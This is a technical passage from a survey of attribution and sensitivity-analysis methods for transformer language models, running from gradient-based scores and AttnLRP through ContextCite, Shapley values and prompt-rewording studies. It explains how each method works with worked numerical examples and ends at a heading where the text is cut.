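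Sarpong and Commey list the average input, samples from the training data and structured references, such as a paraphrase of the sentence, as other possible baselines. Each changes what the attribution measures. With a paraphrase as the baseline, for instance, a word can get credit only for what the paraphrase does not preserve. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because a user who doesn't already know the right explanation has no criterion for choosing the baseline.

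### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs neither a line of intermediate inputs nor an explicit baseline. Researchers introduced it in 2015, two years before Integrated Gradients, but adapting it to transformers took much longer. It takes the value of the output as a stock of relevance and distributes this stock backwards, one layer at a time. At a linear layer, each neuron's relevance $R_j$ goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

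$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The contribution $z_{ij}$ is the value of input $i$ multiplied by the weight that connects it to neuron $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, its inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (a property called conservation), except for the share that goes to the constants many layers add.

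This rule alone does not improve much on gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result in ReLU networks without added constants. In the saturation example, the output at $x = 2$ is the constant 1 minus 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant and $x$ again gets none. LRP's advantage is that its designers can write a separate rule for each kind of layer, including those where gradients are misleading.

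In exchange, LRP loses implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. When two factors are multiplied, AttnLRP, the transformer version of LRP, splits the credit equally between them. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each number 8 in either order.

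You et al. then built two small image classifiers with identical weights that did their multiplications in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. However, these classifiers had no softmax. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so it is unclear how much this flaw matters in practice.

### Normalisation and softmax

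Transformers rescale each position's vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. The vector (3, 4) divided by its length becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8). Because enlarging the whole vector doesn't change the output, gradient times input gives scores that nearly cancel out at such a layer. Achtibat and colleagues explain that a straightforward version of LRP would lose about 99 per cent of the relevance here, and a model has dozens of these layers. AttnLRP uses an earlier fix that treats the divisor as a fixed number and passes the relevance through unchanged.

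The softmax inside attention is harder to handle. CP-LRP, an older version of LRP for transformers, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. It therefore cannot credit a word for influencing where a head attends. When a prompt ends with a question, the question's words may matter largely because they determine which part of the passage the heads take information from.

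AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between weights and values, and then passes the weights' half back through the softmax:

$$R_i = a_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention score, $s_i$ is the weight it produces and $R'_i$ is the relevance of that weight. This is gradient times input applied to a single step. It doesn't conserve relevance exactly. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that the softmax gives equal weights even when all scores are zero, as if it contained a constant.

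Arras and colleagues tested these methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the log-odds of the two forms and counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores (in per cent, for correct predictions only):

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
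| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP on BERT but hardly better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods differs between model families. The same caution applies to their test as to Yin and Neubig's grammar test.

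Fixing the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, looks better when methods are judged by their agreement with leave-one-out. On short film reviews classified by BERT, You and colleagues report a correlation with leave-one-out of 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, with most of the improvement coming from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But AttnLRP did better in the deletion test on LLaMA 2-7b, scoring 10.93 on Wikipedia text against 7.85 for CP-LRP, so no single treatment of the softmax is best for all models and purposes.

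AttnLRP is practical because it needs only one backward pass, even for long texts. Arras and colleagues showed how to compute its scores by changing a few layers so that their outputs stay the same but their gradients follow the LRP rules. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives the scores, and on Llama-3.2-1B this method runs about 1.5 times as fast as the original software. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP for their study of model failures, which included agent tasks whose prompts averaged about 12,400 tokens. They found its scores informative for some failures and of little help with others.

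The backward run also yields scores for neurons inside the model. When Phi-1.5 completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. Because they changed both neurons at once, the new answer does not show how much the cold neuron contributed to the original one.

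### Choosing what to differentiate

A single logit is an awkward target when several continuations are equally good. Liu and colleagues address this with three variants of the gradient's length, which they call Jacobian Scopes. Each starts from the final vector $y$, from which the model computes all its logits, and measures how far a tiny change to token $t$ could move $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

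$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises one token's logit, so its score equals the length of the plain gradient. Applied to LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues interpret this as possible political bias. Because a length is never negative, the result alone cannot show whether "Columbia" made "liberal" more or less likely. Replacing the name with another university's would test this directly.

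Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole probability distribution most. In a translation of Dante, the model gave "world" a high probability as the translation of "mondo", and Fisher Scope attributed the prediction mainly to that word. For the line "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi", the model gave similar probabilities to several openings, each leading to a different English phrasing. Fisher Scope spread the influence over the source phrase, whereas using the logit of any one opening would have explained only an arbitrary choice among them.

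Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence by measuring how strongly each input token affects the length of $y$. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. The method suits number sequences, where the model spreads its prediction over neighbouring values. When LLaMA continued a chaotic but patterned series, the most influential numbers came from earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

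Liu and colleagues ran their deletion test on six models and two datasets. The best of the three scopes outperformed the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations. Of the other two, one was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients was clearly better in the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B. Most margins were small. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, on the passages that need long-range context, deleting the tokens chosen by Fisher Scope lowered the log-probability by 1.32, compared with 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. The comparison also favored the new methods by taking the best of three of them but the best of only two older ones, and it did not include AttnLRP. Fisher and Temperature Scope usually did at least as well as methods aimed at the correct word, although neither takes that word into account.

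### Small changes and deletions

A gradient is the slope at the actual text, so its estimates are exact only for very small changes. Deleting a word or replacing it with a blank moves its vector a long way, and the slope may change completely over that distance. The gradient can therefore overestimate the word's effect, as with the product of query and key, or underestimate it, as on a plateau.

A gradient also describes each change on its own. Edin and colleagues prove that this hides influential tokens in attention. The slope of the output $f$ with respect to one attention score $a_j$ is

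$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $g_j$ is the slope with respect to the weight $s_j$. Suppose that a head puts weights of 0.5 on each of two tokens with the same value vector. Lowering one score only shifts weight to the other token, $g_j - g_k$ is zero, and so is the gradient. Removing one of the tokens would change nothing either, although the output depends on having at least one of them.

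Edin and colleagues estimate the effect of removing both by flattening the attention weights during the backward pass, which brings in tokens with different values and keeps the gradient from vanishing. Combined with corrections for normalisation and double counting, this method outperformed existing gradient methods across several language models and tasks.

Integrated Gradients takes large steps, but it differs from deleting a word because it fades all the words together, while leave-one-out removes one word and keeps the rest intact. You et al. found no useful correlation between the two methods in BERT, with values of −0.05 on short film reviews and 0.00 on longer ones.

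## How does sensitivity analysis find what an output depends on?

Sensitivity analysis changes the text and runs the model again, whereas a gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change. It is hard to decide what to change, and to interpret the result when several parts of the text carry the same information or matter only in combination.

Sensitivity analysis covers several kinds of experiment. In some, researchers remove or hide parts of a prompt to see which parts the output depends on. In others, they reword the prompt without changing its meaning to see whether the answer depends on the phrasing. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some researchers therefore collect many answers to both the original prompt and an altered one, and compare the two sets.

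### Leave-one-out

For a context of 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 99 runs, including one on the full text. Its scores become misleading when parts of the text overlap, as the two adjectives in the soup review did. Suppose someone asks a model when a museum opens, and the context says both "The museum opens at nine" and "Visitors can enter from 9 a.m." For simplicity, the output counts as 1 if the model answers "nine" and as 0 otherwise. Removing either sentence leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and both sentences score 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence about the gift shop.

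Now suppose the context instead says "The museum opens an hour after the library" and "The library opens at eight." The model needs both sentences, so removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each sentence scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the whole context raised the output by only 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives too much credit to evidence that works jointly, as well as too little to repeated evidence.

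Removing pairs of sentences would reveal the overlap, but 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs. A fact that appears three times would require removing triples, and there are 152,096 of those. Even removing one unit at a time takes a lot of compute when the units are words in a long document. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers several shortcuts, one of which is to compute the scores with a smaller model than the target model. The smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores matched the target model's.

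### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several parts at once and lets a regression work out which of them mattered. It first makes many copies of the text with a random selection of words missing from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the output from the words that remain:

$$\hat{f}(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

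Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the word's score. LIME fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to zero, so the explanation includes only a few words.

The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text. LIME users choose the measure of resemblance by rule of thumb, and this choice affects the scores (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *ContextCite*). If the measure favours copies with only one word missing, the result is close to leave-one-out and has the same problem with repeated evidence. Users also choose the number of runs, and because the copies are random, too few runs can produce different scores each time the analysis is repeated.

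### Shapley values

Shapley values replace the rule of thumb with a principle from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine adding the parts of the text one by one in some order and noting how much the output rises when part $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

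Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

Two sentences can be added in only two orders. If either sentence is enough for the model to give the museum's opening time, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. If the model needs both, the second one added produces the whole increase, and each again averages 0.5. The scores add up to 1 in both cases, as completeness requires, but a user who sees 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether deleting one sentence would change the answer.

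The exact calculation needs the output for every possible selection of parts, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ parts. Ten sentences take 1,024 runs, and 98 sentences would take about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 how to estimate Shapley values with LIME's procedure instead. Their method, Kernel SHAP, weights each run by a formula rather than by its resemblance to the original input. With ten parts, a run that removes one of them counts 70 times as much as a run that removes five. The user again chooses the number of runs, and fewer runs make the estimate less precise.

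### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for language models that answer from a supplied context, such as a set of retrieved articles. It asks which sentences led the model to write a particular statement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, compute the probability $p$ that the model would write the original statement.
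3. Convert this probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model with LASSO, giving all runs equal importance, and use its weights as the sentences' scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 runs to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. It can use fewer runs than there are sentences because most sentences don't affect a given statement. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. The same runs work for every statement in the response. But the weights belong to particular sentences, so a new question or context needs new runs, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry point out in *Learning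 to Attribute with Attention* (2025).

Cohen-Wang, Shah and their colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models and three datasets of questions and news summaries. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the statement's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity in meaning. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs. In another experiment, they planted instructions in the context that took over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

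A sentence can support a statement and still get a low score, because the model may have learned the fact in training and not have used the context at all. This is the correct result for a method that looks for causes. Repetition poses a harder problem, since a weighted sum cannot represent "any one of these is enough". In both versions of the museum example, a linear fit without the LASSO penalty gives each sentence 0.5, and its predictions are wrong by 0.25 for every possible selection of sentences. The more copies of a fact there are, the smaller its weights become:

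| Method | Runs for $n$ parts | Score if either of two suffices | Score if the answer needs both | Score if any of five suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values (exact) | $2^n$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Linear fit, all runs equal | user's choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

With five copies, a sentence makes a difference only if the other four are missing, which happens in one in 16 random versions. LASSO may then set all five weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few runs and checking whether the surrogate model predicts them. This check would catch the failure if some of those runs remove every copy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that the surrogate predicted the effects of removing single words less well than those of removing sentences, possibly because words depend more strongly on each other.

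### Interactions between inputs

One way to keep redundancy and joint evidence apart is to score groups of words as well as single ones. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, define the interaction of a group $S$ as the part of the output that appears only when all its members are present:

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

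The interaction between two sentences is the output with both, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. If either sentence is enough on its own, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which is negative because the sentences overlap. If the model needs both, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Qin and colleagues give the example of "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only together.

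Interactions also explain the conflicting scores in the museum example. Leave-one-out adds up every interaction a sentence takes part in, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$ in the redundant case and $0 + 1 = 1$ in the joint case. Shapley values split each interaction equally among its members, which gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in the redundant case and $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ in the joint case.

The full set of interactions reproduces the output for every possible selection of words, but computing it takes as many runs as computing exact Shapley values. A multiple-choice question from the paper, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the options, so analysing it fully takes 8,192 runs. Most of the interactions are close to zero. Qin and colleagues report that the largest 3 to 5 per cent were enough to reproduce the outputs with little error.

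### Deletion, masking and replacement

All these methods depend on how a word's absence is defined. Deleting the word moves later words forward and may break the grammar. Masking it puts a neutral placeholder in its position, which preserves the length of the text. Replacing it with another word can keep the sentence grammatical but adds new information.

Deleting a word and replacing it test different things. Deleting "nine" from "The museum opens at nine" leaves an unfinished sentence, and the model's answer shows what it does without the information. Replacing "nine" with "ten" gives the model a different fact, so the change in its answer reflects both the loss of the old word and the effect of the new one. The probability of "nine" would probably drop more after the replacement, even though both edits target the same word.

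Deleting a word, replacing it with a placeholder, or swapping in a random word can each produce text unlike anything in the training data. Deletion leaves fragments such as "The soup was and the waiter was delightful." BERT was trained partly by filling in placeholders, but a model trained only to continue ordinary text may never have been trained on one. A random replacement can turn a sentence into nonsense. In all three cases, the output may change because the text has become strange, and that effect is then wrongly counted in the original word's score.

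Removing whole sentences does less harm to the grammar, but it can still change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, and then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The altered text still reads normally, so it gives no sign that the deletion has changed who visits San Francisco as well as removing where Charlie lives.

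A partial remedy is to remove several irrelevant passages of similar length and see how much the output changes. This roughly shows how much of a score comes from disruption alone. It does not help with changes of meaning like the one in the Charlie example.

### Averaging over possible replacements

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They ask how likely the response would be if the word in one position were unknown, and calculate this by trying every token in the model's vocabulary. The score for the token at position $i$ of prompt $p$, given response $r$, is

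$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)\; P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at position } i)}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and weights each replacement $t$ by how well it fits the surrounding text, so nonsensical replacements add almost nothing to it. A left-to-right model computes the probability of a token given the words before it, but not how well the token fits the words that follow. The researchers therefore multiply this probability by the probability of the rest of the prompt after that token, and rescale the products to add up to 1.

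Suppose that a response has a probability of 0.6 when the prompt contains the actual word and 0.2 when it contains the only plausible alternative. If both words are equally likely given the rest of the prompt, the average is 0.4 and the score is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual word 99 per cent certain, the average is 0.596 and the score is less than 0.01. The redundancy problem therefore also applies to single tokens, because a word that readers could guess from its surroundings gets almost no credit, however much the response depends on the information it carries.

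Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. In all but the two oldest models, tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones that the rest of the prompt made predictable. Negative scores, which mean that other tokens would have made the response more likely, helped identify awkward prompts. One prompt labelled its text as a "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled response, and the second half of the label, "age", had a negative score because the model preferred the ending of "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a clear answer.

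The method compared well with LIME and four others on standard tests of faithfulness, but seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. It also takes a lot of computation, since a 30-token prompt requires 1.5 million evaluations when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely replacements, which would considerably reduce the number of evaluations.

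### Comparing collections of answers

Users of a closed model often see only its text, which varies from run to run. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces distribution-based sensitivity analysis for this situation. The method replaces a word with close synonyms, one at a time, and samples many answers (40 in the published code) to each version of the prompt. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so answers with the same content have similar vectors even if their wording differs.

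The method then compares the answers to the original prompt, $Y$, with the answers to the altered prompt, $Y'$, using the energy distance:

$$E = 2\,\bar{d}(Y, Y') - \bar{d}(Y, Y) - \bar{d}(Y', Y')$$

Each $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between pairs of answers. If answers from different prompts are 0.30 apart on average, and answers within the two collections are 0.20 and 0.24 apart, the energy distance is $0.60 - 0.44 = 0.16$. Subtracting the distances within the collections removes the variation that would occur even if the prompt stayed the same.

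To test whether a distance could be due to chance, the program mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and computes the distance again. It repeats this 500 times. If random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the word probably has an effect. A prompt with 50 different words and three synonyms for each needs 6,040 generated answers.

In a legal contract, words such as "agreement" and "California" had the most influence on the model's answers, while "product" and "governed" had little. In a patient's case notes, the analysis found no significant effect for any of the five highest-ranked words, which Rauba and colleagues took as confirmation that the model was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because a test with a limited number of samples can easily miss a real effect.

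They also compared the word rankings of seven models, including GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. This may mean that the models depend on different words, but random variation in the samples would also lower the correlations. Repeating the analysis on the same model would show by how much. The examples illustrate the method on older models. With this method, a word can be essential to the answer and still score low, because a good synonym preserves the meaning. For instance, changing "nine" to "9" should not affect a model's answer about the museum.

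### Rewording the whole question

Rewording tests extend this idea from single words to whole prompts. They show whether an answer depends on features of the text that should not matter, but they do not rank the words. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and tested 13 models on them, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the rewordings and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent kept the meaning of the original question.

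Average accuracy mostly changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but many individual answers changed. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed almost the same when the researchers took the most common result across all wordings of each question. However, that result differed from the one for the original wording on 14 per cent of the questions, and the wordings did not all produce the same result on 30 per cent. Accuracy held steady because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Small Qwen 3 models had the highest rates on these two measures, at 23 and almost 48 per cent respectively. Larger models and those that reasoned before answering were more consistent.

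*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger figures for eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On average, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording. However, each problem had about 20 rewordings, and this gap grows as rewordings are added. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of making a correct answer wrong, accuracy on any one rewording would fall by only a twentieth, but only 36 per cent of correct answers would stay correct across all 20.

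The effects of single rewordings are more informative. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9 per cent of correct answers wrong, while adding blank space did so for 11.7 per cent. But only language models checked the rewordings and graded the answers. Also, Qwen3-8B solved 48 per cent of the original school mathematics problems in this study but 93 per cent in that of Faghih and colleagues, who used the same benchmark. This unexplained difference is far too large to be due to the sample of problems, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how Thakur and colleagues ran or graded the models.

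The grading method can make a model appear sensitive to its prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. Under a conventional automatic scoring method, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on a science test had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the deviation fell to 0.5 points. Human graders then checked the answers to 300 questions and found that correctness was the same across all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions and varied with the template for the other 27 per cent.

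Newer models seem less sensitive to rewording, at least on some tasks. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases that involve a conflict of values. Rewording a case changed the models' decisions no more often than repeating the identical case, whereas reversing its ethical content changed them far more often. Without the identical repeat, a study may attribute random variation to the wording. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored information about a user, rewording 50 test items changed the failure rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 36 to 34 per cent and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 68 to 76 per cent. Such overall rates can hide offsetting changes to individual answers, as they did in GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA.

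An explanation can change with the wording even if the answer does not. Qin and colleagues made small changes to the template around multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and recomputed the interactions between the words of the question. In their examples, 60 to 80 per cent of the important interactions reversed their sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, although the model chose the same option. The formula may cause part of this instability. It calculates the interaction of four words by adding and subtracting 16 outputs, nearly all for texts with words missing, so small changes in each output can add up. This would fit their finding that interactions between many words were the least stable. Still, a highlighted word in a single prompt is weak evidence about how a model treats the question in general.

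### Dependence without a route

If deleting "The museum opens at nine" changes the answer, the answer depends on that sentence, but the deletion does not show how the model used it. An attention head may have copied "nine" directly to the last position, or earlier layers may have stored the opening time at the word "museum", where a later head read it. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite cannot distinguish these routes because they depend only on the model's outputs (implementation invariance). The same limit applies to interactions, which Qin and colleagues describe as a model's internal logic but compute entirely from its outputs. Shilpika and colleagues state that their scores give no information about the model's decision process.

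An output can also depend on the context indirectly, through text the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a response that takes a person's year of birth, 1990, from the context and then gives their age as 34. When ContextCite analyses the statement about age, it leaves the earlier statement about the year of birth in place, and the model can work out the age from that. The source sentence in the context may then get a score near zero, although the model would not have written "34" without it.

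## Why do the tools disagree about the same sentence?

The tools can disagree even when the model is a single attention head reading three words. A model this small has no earlier layers that mix the words and no random sampling, so its scores can be computed exactly by hand. Any disagreement must therefore arise because the scores measure different things.

### Three words, four scores

Suppose that a sentiment classifier computes its output as

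$$f = \sum_t a_t u_t$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$ and $u_t$ is the push that the word's value vector gives the output. A positive $f$ means a positive review. The classifier reads "popular", "dull" and "film" with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and pushes of 0.1, −2 and 0.5. The output is $0.06 - 0.60 + 0.05 = -0.49$, so the classifier calls the review negative. Four ways of scoring the words give these results:

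| Score | Formula | popular | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $a_t$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention times value | $a_t u_t$ | 0.06 | −0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention score | $a_t(u_t - f)$ | 0.354 | −0.453 | 0.099 |
| Leave-one-out | $a_t(u_t - f)/(1 - a_t)$ | 0.885 | −0.647 | 0.110 |

Judged by size, attention and leave-one-out rank "popular" first, while the other two scores rank "dull" first.

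Attention times value splits the output into its three terms, so these scores add up to −0.49. The gradient measures how the output changes when a word's attention score, before the softmax, rises slightly. This shifts weight to that word from the others, so the output rises only if the word's push is above the weighted average, which is $f$ itself. "Popular" has a push of only 0.1, but that is well above −0.49, so raising its score raises the output.

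Leave-one-out deletes the word. The other weights then add up to only $1 - a_t$, and the softmax scales them back up to 1:

$$f_{-t} = \frac{f - a_t u_t}{1 - a_t}$$

Subtracting this from the original output gives the formula in the table:

$$f - f_{-t} = \frac{f(1 - a_t) - f + a_t u_t}{1 - a_t} = \frac{a_t(u_t - f)}{1 - a_t}$$

The leave-one-out score is therefore the gradient score divided by the combined weight of the other words. For a word with a weight of 0.01, the two scores differ by about 1 per cent. For "popular", the leave-one-out score is 2.5 times the gradient score, which moves the word from second place to first.

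Deleting "popular" raises the attention weight of "dull" from 0.3 to 0.75, and the output falls by 0.885 to −1.375. Only 0.06 of that drop comes from losing the direct contribution of "popular". The other 0.825 comes from its attention shifting to the remaining words, mostly to "dull".

The result changes if a neutral token replaces the word, with a push of zero and the same share of attention. No attention moves to other words, so the replacement has an effect of $a_t u_t$, and "dull" ranks first with −0.60, against 0.06 for "popular". A real placeholder may draw less attention than the original word. If it has half the word's weight before rescaling, the scores are 0.296 for "popular" and −0.619 for "dull". In this example, "popular" ranks first only if the placeholder draws less than about 15 per cent of what the word drew. Two programs that both offer leave-one-out can rank the same words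 differently if one deletes the word and the other masks it.

Deleting a token and replacing it give the most different results for attention sinks. If a start marker has a weight of 0.95 and a push of zero, replacing it with a neutral token that receives the same weight doesn't change the output, but deleting it multiplies the output by 20.

### The same formulas in a trained classifier

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas of this kind for a classifier with a single layer of attention heads, which they trained on film reviews. Each head collects value vectors for a special classification token, and a linear layer turns the result into a number. The classifier's output is the average of these numbers over the heads. The model pads short reviews to a fixed window of 256 tokens.

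Their Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient with respect to a word's vector $x_t$. For one head, in the notation used above, it is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = a_t\left[\,W_v^\top w + \frac{u_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce the value and the key, $q$ is the query, and $w$ holds the weights of the final linear layer. Changing the word's vector alters both what the head copies from the word (the $W_v$ term) and how much attention the word receives (the $W_k$ term). The $W_k$ term contains $a_t(u_t - f)$, the gradient from the three-word example.

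Multiplying this gradient by the word's vector gives gradient times input:

$$x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f = a_t u_t + r_t\, a_t (u_t - f)$$

where $r_t$ is the word's attention score before the softmax. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce the weights in the example, and gradient times input would then be 0.69 for "popular", −1.10 for "dull" and 0.05 for "film".

Theorem 5.1 concerns LIME, which here replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words. With enough altered copies of the text, LIME's score for a word that occurs once approaches

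$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(a_t u_t - a_h u_h)$$

where $a_h$ and $u_h$ are the attention weight and push of the placeholder in the same position. The factor of 3/2 is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula has no term for attention that moves to other words, because the theorem assumes a window much longer than the text. The padding then holds most of the attention, and replacing one word hardly changes the total. With a neutral placeholder, LIME's scores are simply one and a half times attention times value.

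Gradient times input and LIME therefore share the term $a_t u_t$, whereas an attention map contains only $a_t$. If a word has a push of zero, LIME with a neutral placeholder gives it no credit, even if the word receives a lot of attention. This helps explain why attention ranked "popular" first in the review and the other methods did not.

The theorems are exact or nearly exact only for a simple model with no feed-forward networks and no later layers that could amplify or cancel a head's contribution. The LIME theorem also assumes that no word occurs twice, although its predictions came close to LIME's actual scores for a 99-token review with repeated words. To test whether the link between attention and LIME holds in a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers of six heads. For one review, LIME's scores had a correlation of −0.42 with the average attention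 in the first layer, and their absolute values had a correlation of 0.67. A single review is weak evidence, and the first layer favours agreement because each vector there still belongs mostly to one word.

### Why one number per word is too few

In the three-word example, each word has two properties: how it pushes the output and how much attention it receives. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer cannot in general behave like a model that gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up. For example, if a text contains only the word "dull", the head averages identical value vectors, so the output is −2 whether the word appears once or five times. An additive model that gives −2 for one "dull" would give −10 for five.

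The proof leaves out word-order information, which real transformers receive and could in theory use to count repetitions. To check whether this matters in practice, Leemann and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on artificial texts in which every word added a fixed amount. When they gave the models "perfect" repeated many times, the outputs stayed almost constant.

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that gives each word two scores, a value and an importance. It has the same form as the three-word classifier, with the importance scores determining the attention weights. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it would push a text towards a positive verdict only if there were hardly any other words. They tested several surrogates by removing up to ten random words from sentences and using each surrogate to predict the model's new output.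 Their own surrogate had up to 70 per cent less error than the closest competitor.

With both scores, the results for "popular" no longer conflict. The word has a small value and a high importance, so masking it has little effect but deleting it has a large effect. A coloured text with one shade per word can show only one of these results.

### Measured disagreement

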